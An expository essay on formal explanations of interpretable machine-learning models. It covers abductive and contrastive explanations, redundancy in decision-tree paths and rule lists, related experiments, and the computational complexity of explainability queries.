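- Centre no, top-left no, bottom-right yes, bottom-left no, top-right no. The board differs at the top-right.
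- Centre no, top-left yes, bottom-left no, top-right no. The board differs at the top-left and the top-right.

X holds the bottom-right and top-right squares, which therefore blocks every path to class 0 and makes {3,5} sufficient. The differences, {3}, {5} and {2,5}, also give the contrastive explanations, once {2,5} is dropped because it contains {5}. Programs that explain trees work in much the same way. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider this too much for the average person to keep track of, which is plausible for a tree with 4,096 leaves, where a person might have to compare their case with 2,000 paths. Someone who had learned the method could probably manage three paths.

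A path can also mislead in another way. For the board (0,0,1,0,0), the tree again predicts 0 after five tests, and the path includes the fact that X holds the bottom-right square. A reader who lists the path would give this as a reason for class 0, but holding the bottom-right square can only help towards class 1 in this tree. The abductive explanation is {1,4,5}, meaning that X does not hold the centre, bottom-left or top-right square. The contrastive explanations are {1}, {4} and {5}, since taking any one of those squares would change the prediction.

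### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

For both boards, the abductive explanation contains exactly one feature from each contrastive explanation. This follows from a general theorem that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of every set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of the sets.

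The proof by Izza and colleagues relies on the formulas for "sufficient" and "can change the prediction" being negations of each other. For any set of features $X$, either the values in $X$ determine the class or some change to the other features can change it, but not both.

Every abductive explanation $A$ shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation $C$. If they shared none, someone could flip the class by changing features in $C$ while leaving all the values in $A$ alone, which is impossible because those values are sufficient for the class.

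In the other direction, take any set $H$ that contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If $H$ were not sufficient, changing some features outside $H$ would flip the class. Those features would include a whole contrastive explanation with no feature in $H$, which contradicts the choice of $H$. So the sufficient sets are the hitting sets, and the irreducible sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Swapping the roles of the two kinds of explanation proves the other half of the theorem.

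Marques-Silva traces this result to research on diagnosing faulty systems, in which Raymond Reiter related irreducible conflicts to irreducible repairs in 1987. For example, suppose a host is planning a dinner and Ann won't sit with Bob or with Carl. The conflicts are {Ann, Bob} and {Ann, Carl}. The host can leave out Ann or leave out both Bob and Carl, and each of these repairs contains someone from each conflict.

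The theorem lets a reader who has found all the explanations of one kind work out all those of the other kind without going back to the model. It also implies that a feature appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive explanation. For the approved applicant with a guarantor, debt appears in no explanation of either kind. Her debt is not part of why she got the loan, and no irreducible change that would lose her the loan involves it.

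### A decision list whose fired rule is not enough

Reading off a path in a tree gives an answer that is at least sufficient. With a decision list, a reader who quotes the rule that fired may get an answer that is simply false. A list of four rules is enough to show this:

1. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if $x_2 = 1$ and $x_4 = 1$, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if $x_2 = 0$ and $x_4 = 1$, predict 0.
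4. Otherwise, predict 1.

For the input (0,1,0,1), rule 1 doesn't apply, and rule 2 fires and predicts 0. The natural answer to the why-question is {2,4}, the features in rule 2's condition, but these are not sufficient for the prediction. The point (1,1,1,1) has the same values for $x_2$ and $x_4$, yet rule 1 fires first there and predicts 1.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a procedure that always yields a sufficient set:

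1. Take all the features in the condition of the rule that fired.
2. For each earlier rule that predicts a different class, add the first feature in its condition whose value prevents that rule from firing.

It works because, with the added features, no earlier rule that predicts a different class can fire. An earlier rule that predicts the same class might fire on another input, but the prediction would not change. If no earlier rule fires, the original rule does.

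In the example, the procedure starts with {2,4} and finds that rule 1 predicts a different class. The first value that blocks rule 1 is $x_1 = 0$, so the answer becomes {1,2,4}. This is sufficient but reducible. If $x_2$ changes to 0, rule 2 stops firing, but rule 3 fires and predicts the same class. Rules 2 and 3 together cover every case with $x_4 = 1$ that rule 1 doesn't cover, so $x_2$ makes no difference to any prediction. The answer shrinks to {1,4}. It can't shrink further, because rule 1 could fire without $x_1$ and the last rule could fire without $x_4$.

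To remove $x_2$, the reader has to look at a rule after the one that fired. Getting a prediction from a decision list only requires reading up to the rule that fired, but someone who stops there can't tell that $x_2$ is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point this out with their own longer list.

{1,4} is also not the only correct answer. Rule 1 needs both $x_1$ and $x_3$ to be 1, so $x_3 = 0$ blocks it just as well, which makes {3,4} another abductive explanation. The contrastive explanations show that there are no others. Class 1 can come only from rule 1 or rule 4. Making rule 1 fire requires changing both $x_1$ and $x_3$, and reaching rule 4 requires changing $x_4$, because with $x_4 = 1$ either rule 2 or rule 3 would fire first. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1,3} and {4}. A minimal hitting set of these contains 4 and either 1 or 3, so the abductive explanations are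 {1,4} and {3,4}, and an examiner should accept either.

When a prediction has several irreducible answers, they may differ in length. This happens in a seven-rule list from *No silver bullet*:

1. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_6$ are all 1, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$, predict 1.
4. Otherwise, if $x_4 = 1$ and $x_6 = 1$, predict 0.
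5. Otherwise, if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$, predict 1.
6. Otherwise, if $x_6 = 1$, predict 0.
7. Otherwise, predict 1.

When all six features are 0, rule 5 fires and the class is 1. (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev misread their list, giving the class as 0 and attributing it to the last rule, but their explanations are correct for class 1.) The by-hand procedure starts with {1,3}, adds $x_2$ to block rule 2, and adds $x_4$ to block rule 4. Removing the unnecessary features from {1,2,3,4} leaves {1,4}.

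But all three rules that predict 0 require $x_6 = 1$, so {6} is also an abductive explanation, and it is half as long. Removing features from the procedure's answer can't produce {6}, because that answer doesn't include $x_6$. Both answers satisfy the definition, which requires only that no feature can be removed, not that the answer be the shortest possible. The definition is therefore more lenient than the appeal to Occam's razor might suggest.

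### The same answers, with different amounts of work

The formulas for both kinds of explanation refer only to the function $\kappa$, the input and the feature space, not to trees, rules or weights. Two models that agree on every point in feature space therefore have the same abductive and contrastive explanations, however different they look. For the approved applicant with debt and a guarantor, the one correct answer is {income, guarantor}, whichever of its four models the bank prints.

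The work she must do to find the answer depends on the version. In the decision set, the rule that applies to her is "if she has a steady income and a guarantor, approve", so she can read the answer directly from the rule. In the decision list, she needs the guarantor for rule 3 to apply and the steady income to keep rule 1 from applying. Rule 2 would also approve her, so she can ignore it, and the procedure gives the right answer without any trimming. Only the tree adds the debt to her answer.

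Explaining an approval by the linear model takes some arithmetic. The model gives income, guarantor and debt weights of 2, 1 and −1, and approves any score of at least 2. To check whether a set of features guarantees approval, the user assumes the worst about all the others. With income and a guarantor fixed, the worst case is debt, which gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and an approval. Without the guarantor the score could fall to 1, and without the income to 0, so the explanation needs both.

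Rewriting a model can also remove the difficulty altogether. The four-rule list becomes shorter if one merges its second and third rules:

1. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if $x_4 = 1$, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, predict 1.

This computes the same function, and for the input (0,1,0,1) the by-hand procedure now gives {1,4} immediately. Similarly, the tic-tac-toe tree predicts 1 exactly when X holds the centre or at least one corner on each diagonal. From this rule, a reader can see immediately that X holding the bottom-right and top-right squares is enough for a prediction of 1.

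A rule list can look much more complicated than the function it computes. Another example in *No silver bullet* is a list of five rules and a default, which together use five features. When all five features are 1, the rule that fires tests all of them. Yet the whole list predicts 1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. A reader who worked this out would understand the list better than someone who could only apply it, although both would predict every case correctly.

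Comprehensibility in this sense therefore depends on how the model is written and who is reading it, while the correct answers depend only on the function. The definition doesn't specify how much time the reader has, whether she may use pencil and paper, or whether anyone has taught her a method. With unlimited time, she could answer any why-question by writing out rows. The tic-tac-toe board took eight rows, but thirty yes/no features with two of them fixed would take $2^{28}$, or about 268 million. Lipton's account of simulatability is similarly vague about "reasonable time". Marques-Silva and Ignatiev avoid the problem by choosing a simple method that a person could plausibly follow, such as listing the path or applying the procedure for lists, and checking how many of the features in its answers are unnecessary.

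## Whether decision trees and rule lists pass the test

The features on a path through a decision tree are always sufficient for the prediction, but they are an irreducible answer only if a reader can't leave any of them out. Sometimes she can leave out all but one.

### Paths made almost entirely of unnecessary tests

Suppose a bank flags a loan application for review if it shows at least one of $m$ warning signs. With $x_i = 1$ meaning that sign $i$ is present, the classifier is

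$$f(x_1, \dots, x_m) = x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \dots \vee x_m,$$

where $\vee$ means "or". A tree can compute this by testing the signs in order:

```
Sign 1?
  yes -> flag
  no  -> Sign 2?
           yes -> flag
           no  -> ...
                    Sign m?
                      yes -> flag
                      no  -> pass
```

An application that shows only the last sign is the input $(0, \dots, 0, 1)$. It goes through every test, so its path contains $m$ features. But $x_m = 1$ guarantees a flag whatever the other signs are, so the abductive explanation is $\{m\}$. The redundancy of an explanation is the share of its features that a reader can drop and still have a sufficient explanation. For this path, it is $(m-1)/m$, or 95% for 20 signs.

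Testing the signs in another order doesn't help. Izza and colleagues proved that every tree that computes this function has a path that tests $m$ features when one is enough, as long as the learning algorithm makes no pointless tests. Whichever sign the tree tests first, a "yes" determines the answer and a "no" leaves the same problem with one fewer sign, so some sign always comes last. This is true of even the smallest possible tree, so a better learning algorithm can't fix it.

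The last path is the most redundant in this tree, and an application with the first sign gets a path of length one. But if every flagged application had exactly one of the ten signs, and all ten were equally common, the average redundancy would still be 71%.

The proof is more about the length of paths than about what readers can understand. Anyone looking at this tree can see that every "yes" leads to a flag, and would probably answer "because of sign 20" without mentioning the other 19. So a path can be far longer than the explanation even when the explanation is easy to find. Finding the explanation is harder in the tic-tac-toe tree because the same squares appear in several branches.

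Even a tree with only two tests has a redundant path if there are two classes and neither test is pointless. Say a bank approves only applicants who have an income and no debt, and its tree tests income first. The tree rejects an applicant with an income and a debt after two tests, but the debt alone was enough to reject them, since the tree also rejects everyone without an income. This happens in every such tree because one outcome of the second test must give the same class as the first test's other branch.

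Some trees avoid redundancy. If a bank asks applicants with an income about debts, and applicants without one about a guarantor, all four paths are irreducible. Izza and colleagues show that a tree has no redundancy exactly when each path, read as a rule, contains no condition that could be dropped. They argue that few functions can be represented by such trees. Most of the trees they checked in textbooks and surveys had redundant paths. In published trees from algorithms that search for optimal, often sparse, trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. In some trees learned from larger datasets, a path had over seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones.

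### The 2023 experiment

*No silver bullet* reports an experiment on how much redundancy this causes in practice, for rule lists as well as trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev used public datasets to learn trees with ITI (Incremental Tree Induction) and IAI (Interpretable AI), and rule lists with the well-known CN2 algorithm. They ran IAI twice, with maximum depths of 6 and 8.

For each case in a dataset, they took the answer that their by-hand methods give: the path for a tree, and for a list the rule that fired plus a blocking feature from each earlier rule. A program then dropped features until it could drop no more, and redundancy was

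$$\frac{\text{features in the by-hand answer} - \text{features left}}{\text{features in the by-hand answer}}.$$

For example, cutting five features to two gives 60%. The program looked for an irreducible set rather than the smallest one, so comparing the answers with the shortest possible explanations would have given equal or higher figures.

On many datasets, at least one answer had no unnecessary features, but on some, 80% to 100% of the features in at least one answer were unnecessary. (The figure is 100% only when the model predicts the same class for everything.) Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also averaged the share of unnecessary features over all the cases in each dataset. The highest average for any dataset was about 50% for CN2's lists, about 60% for IAI's trees, and higher still for ITI's trees. These averages are for the worst datasets, so they don't show how redundant the answers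 are on a typical one.

The experiment involved no people. It measured how much redundancy two fixed methods leave behind, on the assumption that people would use those methods. Real readers might do better by noticing unnecessary features, or they might carelessly quote only the rule that fired in a decision list, which gives a shorter explanation that can be false.

*No silver bullet* comes closest to testing a reader when Marques-Silva and Ignatiev inspect a tree themselves. Another research group had published the tree, which diagnoses coronary artery disease and whose longest paths contain 19 conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev couldn't get it in a form that their program could read, so they studied one path by hand and found that at least 10 of its 19 conditions were redundant. This shows that experts can shorten a path by inspection. But even these two, who are among the people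 best prepared to look for an irreducible set of conditions, didn't claim to have found one.

### A short rule list that nearly passes

The rule list for Broward County, which Rudin contrasted with COMPAS, is a fairer test of what supporters of interpretable models recommend. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

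All three rules that predict arrest give irreducible answers. For a 30-year-old with five priors, the answer is "five priors". The reader doesn't have to explain why the earlier rules didn't apply, because they also predict arrest. For a 30-year-old man with one prior, the prediction is "no arrest". The by-hand procedure gives his age and his priors as the answer, and the explanation needs both.

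The procedure leaves redundancy for only one group, women aged 18 to 20 with at most one prior. For a 19-year-old woman with one prior, it uses her sex to block the first rule, her age to block the second, and her priors to block the third. Most readers could probably spot that her sex and priors are enough, because having one prior also blocks the second rule.

Some of the redundancy in the CN2 lists may come from the procedure used to produce the answers rather than from the lists themselves. The by-hand procedure in *No silver bullet* skips earlier rules that predict the same class, but the procedure described for the experiment includes a feature from every earlier rule. If the program followed that description literally, it would have added age to the answer for the 30-year-old with five priors, making the answer 50% redundant.

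### When the rule is already the explanation

In a decision set, unlike a tree, rules that predict different classes can fire on the same input. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, worked out when a person can read an explanation off the rule that fired.

If no rule for a different class can fire on the same input as this rule, its features are sufficient. This result covers rules that test whether features have particular values. If the decision set also contains no such conflicts elsewhere and no redundant conditions, the features in the rule are an abductive explanation, and the reader has nothing left to do. (A default rule for all remaining cases can complicate this, because dropping a condition may leave an applicant with the same class by default.)

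A condition is locally redundant if the rest of the rule already implies it, like "over 40" in a rule that also says "over 60". It is globally redundant if dropping it would only add cases that other rules for the same class already cover. The bank's original loan tree has this second problem. Its four paths give these rules:

- If she has no steady income, refuse.
- If she has a steady income and no debt, approve.
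- If she has a steady income, debt and no guarantor, refuse.
- If she has a steady income, debt and a guarantor, approve.

Dropping "debt" from the last rule would only add applicants with a steady income, a guarantor and no debt, whom the bank already approves. Dropping "steady income" from the refusal rule above it would only add people without a steady income, whom the bank already refuses. These two cuts turn the tree into the decision set that the bank could have printed, in which every rule is an abductive explanation. So the bank can make its policy comprehensible by running a program once before printing, and applicants won't need to run one themselves.

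Siala and colleagues checked whether standard tools produce models that meet these requirements. For decision trees, they counted redundant conditions in trees from scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and from IAI. Some trees predicted classes and others predicted numbers (regression). The table covers the trees whose checks finished within an hour. Its percentages are the average share of conditions that were redundant, counting only trees with at least one redundant condition.

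| Trees | Number checked | Trees with local redundancy | Trees with global redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classes | 175 | 123 (7%) | 175 (33%) |
| IAI, classes | 177 | 82 (3%) | 135 (10%) |
| scikit-learn, numbers | 20 | 20 (18%) | 0 |
| IAI, numbers | 28 | 25 (15%) | 2 (under 1%) |

Every scikit-learn classification tree contained a globally redundant condition. Classification trees from IAI, which searches for optimal trees, had less redundancy, though most still had some. Regression trees hardly ever had global redundancy, because two paths rarely predict the same number. These figures count conditions across a whole tree, so they aren't comparable with the 2023 figures, which concern the answers for individual cases.

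Siala and colleagues found few redundant conditions in decision sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit. But in an average set, about half the pairs of rules with different predictions could fire on the same input. For Boomer, a tool that combines the votes of many rules, the figure was 99%. Siala and colleagues expected this, since Boomer gets its accuracy from combining rules that disagree.

Conflicts between rules are worse than redundancy for someone who wants an explanation. A redundant rule is at least true on its own. But if one rule can overrule another, the rule quoted as the reason for a decision may also fit people who got the opposite result.

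### Does redundancy make a model incomprehensible?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that decision trees, lists and sets aren't suitable for answering why-questions by hand. Their argument needs four claims:

- A comprehensible model lets a person find an answer that is both sufficient and irreducible.
- People who inspect a tree or list would use something like the two by-hand methods.
- Those methods often leave redundant features.
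- People can't remove the redundancy themselves.

The experiments provide good evidence that the methods leave redundancy. The requirement that answers be irreducible is part of a definition, so one can only ask whether it is a good requirement. The claims about people rest on examples and plausibility.

Redundancy in a decision tree's explanation might not matter, because the explanation is still correct. An auditor checking whether a bank applied its tree properly needs the whole path, including the redundant conditions.

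However, a redundant answer carries less information. On the tic-tac-toe board from the 2023 example, the path lists all five features, so it applies to only one board out of 32. The irreducible answer, that X holds the bottom-right and top-right squares, applies to eight. Izza and colleagues also worry that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that determine a diagnosis. They don't test this, but it seems likely when over half of a 19-step path is unnecessary. I think it's reasonable to require irreducibility when someone asks what mattered, but not when they ask what the model did.

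People may also like longer explanations. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) showed crowd workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases. The rules concerned traffic deaths by country, quality of living in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. For mushrooms, a short rule might mention only a foul odour and a long one the veil colour, gill spacing, bruising, number of rings and stalk surface. The workers said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it.

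The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, so workers tended to prefer the longer rules in those two domains. It was close to zero for traffic and films. Workers did not clearly prefer shorter rules in any domain.

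Part of this preference may come from misreading "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, not just the people who belong to both, so an extra condition can seem to make a rule broader. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment for cities and mushrooms with workers who had passed a check on the logical meaning of "and". The correlation for cities disappeared (−0.03), but the correlation for mushrooms fell only to 0.28.

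Earlier studies they review also had mixed results. Medical experts in a 1993 study rejected some learned rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute. In a 2011 study, 100 students found larger models easier to understand for data on labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, but not for data on contact lenses.

This is evidence that shorter rules aren't always more convincing, but it is weaker evidence against irreducible answers. The workers judged whether a rule seemed believable, and nobody checked whether they understood it or could say which conditions mattered. The long rules also weren't just the short rules with unnecessary conditions added. An experiment on redundancy would have to show people "income and guarantor" and "income, debt and guarantor" as reasons for the same approval, then ask what would happen to an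 applicant without the debt.

Even an irreducible explanation can be too long to take in, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev admit. If an application passes the bank's check for 20 warning signs, the only abductive explanation contains all 20 features, because any one sign would have caused a flag. They point to work on probabilistic explanations, which are shorter because the prediction must hold for most values of the other features, not all of them. But counting features can exaggerate the difficulty, since "none of the 20 signs was present" is easy to understand.

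Another complaint is that sufficiency covers impossible inputs. Siala and colleagues give the example of a rule that someone without a job can't earn more than $50,000. Suppose a bank's tree approves applicants who have a job and earn over $50,000 and refuses everyone else. Over the whole feature space, both facts are needed to guarantee approval, because the tree would refuse an unemployed person with a high salary. If no such person can exist, the salary alone is enough.

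So the definition can require features that are unnecessary for any real applicant. Excluding impossible inputs corrects this but doesn't make the path a good explanation. It can only make more sets of features sufficient, so the path may turn out to be even more redundant. The reader also has to know which combinations are impossible, and the printed tree doesn't show this. Siala and colleagues included some constraints of this kind in their checks, for example that a length can't be both 17 and more than 30.

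The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people can't remove the redundancy. For decision lists, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conjecture that any fixed method of explaining by hand will leave redundant features on some list. They don't prove it, and it can't be true without a limit on effort, since a person with unlimited time could write out every row of the truth table. They need to show that no method is both reliable and short enough for a person to carry out, and whether such a method exists depends on the size of the model and on what the reader has learned to do.

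It is also debatable whether the argument refutes Rudin's position. Rudin defines interpretable models by constraints on their form and doesn't promise that readers can extract minimal answers from them. Redundant paths are an objection to the claim that "the model is its own explanation" if it means that a reader can see what the prediction depended on, but not if it means only that the model shows how it reached each prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev don't tell people to abandon trees and lists, and they count the speed with which programs can explain these models as a reason to use them.

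Whether a model passes seems to depend more on its size and how it is written than on whether it is a tree or a list. The Broward list almost passes, the cleaned-up loan rules pass, and a path with 19 tests is very likely too hard for an ordinary reader to follow.

### Short explanations that exist, whether or not anyone finds them

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, define interpretability without reference to the reader. They call a classifier $k$-AXp-interpretable if every input has an abductive explanation with at most $k$ features. A family of models is interpretable if a single $k$ works for every classifier in it. They use "explainability" for the separate question of whether these explanations can be found efficiently.

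Trees of limited depth easily pass this test, even if their paths are redundant. If no path has more than $k$ tests, every prediction has an explanation with at most $k$ features. The number needed can be lower, as in the tic-tac-toe tree, which has paths with five tests although every board has an explanation with at most three features. Linear models, decision lists, random forests and neural networks have no such guaranteed limit, since their explanations may grow with the number of features.

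The definition covers only answers to why-questions, because short answers to why-not questions don't guarantee short answers to why-questions. For example, the parity function predicts 1 if an even number of its $n$ yes/no features are "yes", and 0 otherwise. Changing any one feature changes the prediction, so every contrastive explanation has size 1. But the prediction can't be determined without knowing every feature, so the only abductive explanation contains all $n$ features.

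In the other direction, short abductive explanations do guarantee short contrastive ones. If an applicant's approval has an explanation with at most $k$ features, the applicant's values on those features are sufficient for approval. Any refused applicant would therefore be approved if her values on those features changed to match, which requires changing at most $k$ features.

A majority vote has short explanations but no shallow tree. Suppose a committee of five approves a loan if at least three members vote yes. Any three matching votes explain the decision, so $k = 3$. But a tree tests the votes one at a time, and if the first four are evenly split, it has to test the fifth. In general, a majority function with $2k - 1$ features has explanations of size $k$ but needs a tree of depth $2k - 1$.

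Cooper and colleagues also prove that short explanations imply few explanations. If a classifier with yes/no features is $k$-AXp-interpretable, $k^k$ reasons are enough to cover one class, and $2k^k$ are enough to cover both, no matter how many features there are. Covering both classes therefore takes at most 8 reasons for $k = 2$ and 54 for $k = 3$.

Every reason for approval must contradict every reason for refusal, or one applicant could fit both. The proof starts with one reason for refusal, which has at most $k$ facts. Every reason for approval contradicts at least one of those facts, so at least $1/k$ of the reasons for approval share the same contradicting fact. Unless that fact is enough for approval by itself, some reason for refusal is compatible with it, and repeating the argument with that reason gives a second fact shared by at least $1/k$ of the remaining reasons for approval.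 After $k$ rounds, the remaining reasons share $k$ facts. No reason has more than $k$ facts, so only one can remain, and there were at most $k^k$ reasons for approval at the start.

The bound grows quickly. For $k = 6$ it allows 93,312 reasons across both classes, which is no use to someone with a printout.

Cooper and colleagues used these results to look for alternatives to trees. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) consists of combinations of facts. The facts within each combination are joined by "and", and the combinations are joined by "or". In a $k$-DNF, each combination has at most $k$ facts. A bank that approves applicants using a $k$-DNF can explain any approval by quoting a combination that the applicant meets. Refusals are harder to explain because the applicant has failed every combination, and there may be no short reason.

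Their solution, the nested $k$-DNF, takes its combinations from a grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. For $k = 2$, a bank's grid might be:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | steady income | guarantor |
| Row 2 | savings | no debt |

A combination can use facts from either row or both, up to $k$ in total, but must start from the left of each row it uses. "Income and guarantor", "savings and no debt" and "income and savings" are allowed, but "guarantor and no debt" isn't. Suppose the bank approves anyone who meets "income and guarantor" or "savings and no debt".

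Every refusal now has an explanation with at most one fact from each row. Any combination that uses a fact also uses everything to its left, so if two facts in a row have failed, the one on the left rules out every combination that the other does. If an applicant has no income and has a debt, those two facts are enough to explain her refusal. A tree for the same policy needs paths of up to four tests.

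Cooper and colleagues compared nested $k$-DNFs with CART trees of depth $k$ on 11 datasets, for $k$ from 2 to 6. They describe the accuracy as comparable overall, but the gaps on some datasets were large. At $k = 6$, the trees were 92% accurate on tic-tac-toe and 99% accurate on a banknote dataset, compared with 78% and 90% for the nested formulas. The formulas did better on a diabetes dataset (80% against 77%) and on the artificial Monks-1 problem (91% against 83%). The formulas usually had fewer than half as many combinations as the trees had leaves, although a formula lists the combinations for only one class.

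They didn't test whether people can find the short explanations, but the grid suggests a way to find them by hand. A refused applicant can go through the rows and note the leftmost fact that fails in each. Every combination she failed contains at least one of these facts, so together they are sufficient for the refusal, and there are never more than $k$ of them. One may be redundant, but with so few facts she can check each in turn. A deep tree or a long decision list may have equally short explanations but no comparable shortcut for finding them.

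## Computational difficulty as a measure of how hard a model is to explain

Whether someone can explain a prediction by hand depends partly on the person, so general results about trees or lists are difficult to prove. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their predictions. They wanted to know whether common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks, have a mathematical counterpart.

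### Three questions about a prediction

An explainability query is a precisely stated question about a model's predictions. Barceló and colleagues concentrate on three queries, for models whose features and classes are all yes/no:

- Smallest change: can someone flip the prediction by changing at most $k$ features?
- Smallest sufficient reason: is there a sufficient set with at most $k$ features?
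- Counting completions: with some features fixed and the rest free, how many of the possible inputs get class 1?

The smallest change to an input that would alter the model's decision answers a why-not question. The smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the decision, answers a why question. It is harder to satisfy than an abductive explanation, which only has to be irreducible, meaning that no feature value can be removed without losing the guarantee. Counting completions gives a looser kind of reason by fixing some features and counting how many of the possible inputs get the same decision. For example, a bank might approve three of the four possible loan applicants with a steady income.

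### Easy, hard and harder

A problem is in P, or solvable in polynomial time, if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size, such as its square. Computer scientists treat such problems as easy. If the number of steps instead doubles with each extra feature, 30 features take about a billion steps and 60 take about a billion billion.

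NP contains the problems for which a "yes" is quick to check once someone supplies the evidence. If a friend tells the applicant that changing two particular features would get her the loan, she can check by running the model on the changed application. Finding the two features may take much longer. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial method for any one of them would give one for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

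For problems in coNP, a "no" answer is quick to check. For instance, one counterexample shows that a set of features isn't sufficient. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve other NP problems instantly. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, which researchers believe are harder still.

Barceló and colleagues call one type of model strictly more "c-interpretable" than another for a given query if answering the query for the first type is in one complexity class and answering it for the second is hard for a strictly larger class.

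### Trees against linear models

They applied this definition to decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks. A decision diagram is like a decision tree except that branches can merge again, so every decision tree is also a decision diagram. The table includes a fourth query, which checks whether a given set of features is sufficient.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
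|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first two queries are easy to compute for linear models because a computer can sort the features by importance. For example, the bank's linear model gives 3 points to an applicant with an income, a guarantor and no debt, and she needs 2 for approval. Losing the income would take away 2 points, while losing the guarantor or taking on a debt would take away 1. To find the smallest change that reverses the decision, the computer changes the most important feature first. Without her income, she has 1 point and is refused. To find the smallest sufficient reason, the computer fixes the most important features first. If only her income is fixed, she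 could still drop to 1 point, but fixing both her income and her guarantor guarantees at least 2.

For a tree, the smallest change is also easy to find, by taking the path to the other class that has the fewest mismatches with the applicant. Counting is easy too, because each leaf covers a known share of the feature space. In the loan tree, the approval leaf reached after two tests covers two of the eight possible applicants and the approval leaf reached after three tests covers one, so the tree approves three.

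The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find for decision trees because it has to block every path to the other class with as few features as possible. The feature that blocks the most paths may not belong to the best combination, so a computer can't simply rank features by how many paths they block. Barceló and colleagues prove that this query is NP-complete even for ordinary trees.

Counting is hard for linear models because the computer has to find how many combinations of weights reach the threshold, which resembles counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. But it is only hard when the weights have many digits. If they are small whole numbers, as in the bank's model, a computer can keep a running tally of how many combinations give each total. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can approximate the count efficiently for any linear model. Under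 standard assumptions, neither method works for neural networks.

Whether trees or linear models are easier to explain depends on the question. Trees are easier than neural networks on every question, and linear models are easier on every question except counting, where they are equally hard. Checking that a reason is sufficient is coNP-complete for neural networks, which is a particular problem for applicants. Even if a bank published its network and gave an applicant a reason, checking that the reason was sufficient could be infeasible.

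The NP-complete entry for trees is less damaging than it looks because Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's test requires only an irreducible answer. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) confirms that a computer can find one for a tree in polynomial time by dropping features one at a time.

Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow networks with deep ones. Both fall into the same classes in the table, so the comparison uses a finer theory that measures how the work depends on $k$, the number of changes allowed. For the smallest-change problem, networks with $3t+3$ layers are strictly more c-interpretable than networks with $9t+27$ layers, for any whole number $t \geq 1$. For example, networks with 6 layers are more c-interpretable than networks with 36. The result assumes that the weights have limited precision and relies on an unproven assumption about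 the finer classes. It does not establish a difference between 6 layers and 12.

### Why-not questions about decision lists

Decision lists look at least as readable as decision trees, but they are computationally harder to explain. If a list predicts 0 for some input, deciding whether any change to the input would make it predict 1 is NP-complete.

It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed change by running the list on the changed input. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, we can turn a problem already known to be NP-complete into a question about a list. In the satisfiability problem, a formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause consists of conditions joined by "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. For example,

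$$(x_1 \vee x_2) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee x_3) \wedge (\neg x_2 \vee \neg x_3),$$

where $\neg$ means "not". We write one rule for each clause, which predicts 0 when that clause is false:

1. If $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$, predict 0.
2. Otherwise, if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$, predict 0.
4. Otherwise, predict 1.

The list predicts 1 exactly when no clause is false, that is, when the formula is true. We can start from any input. If the list predicts 1, we already know that the formula can be true. If it predicts 0, some change to the input will flip the prediction exactly when the formula can be true. The list is quick to write, so a fast method for why-not questions about lists would also be a fast method for satisfiability, and hence for every problem in NP. The same argument covers the smallest-change query, since we can set $k$ to the total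 number of features.

The small example shows where the difficulty comes from. On the input (0,0,0), rule 1 fires. Changing $x_1$ stops rule 1 but triggers rule 2, so $x_3$ has to change too. Changing $x_2$ alone would have worked. With three rules, a reader can find this by trial and error, but with hundreds, each change may trigger another rule.

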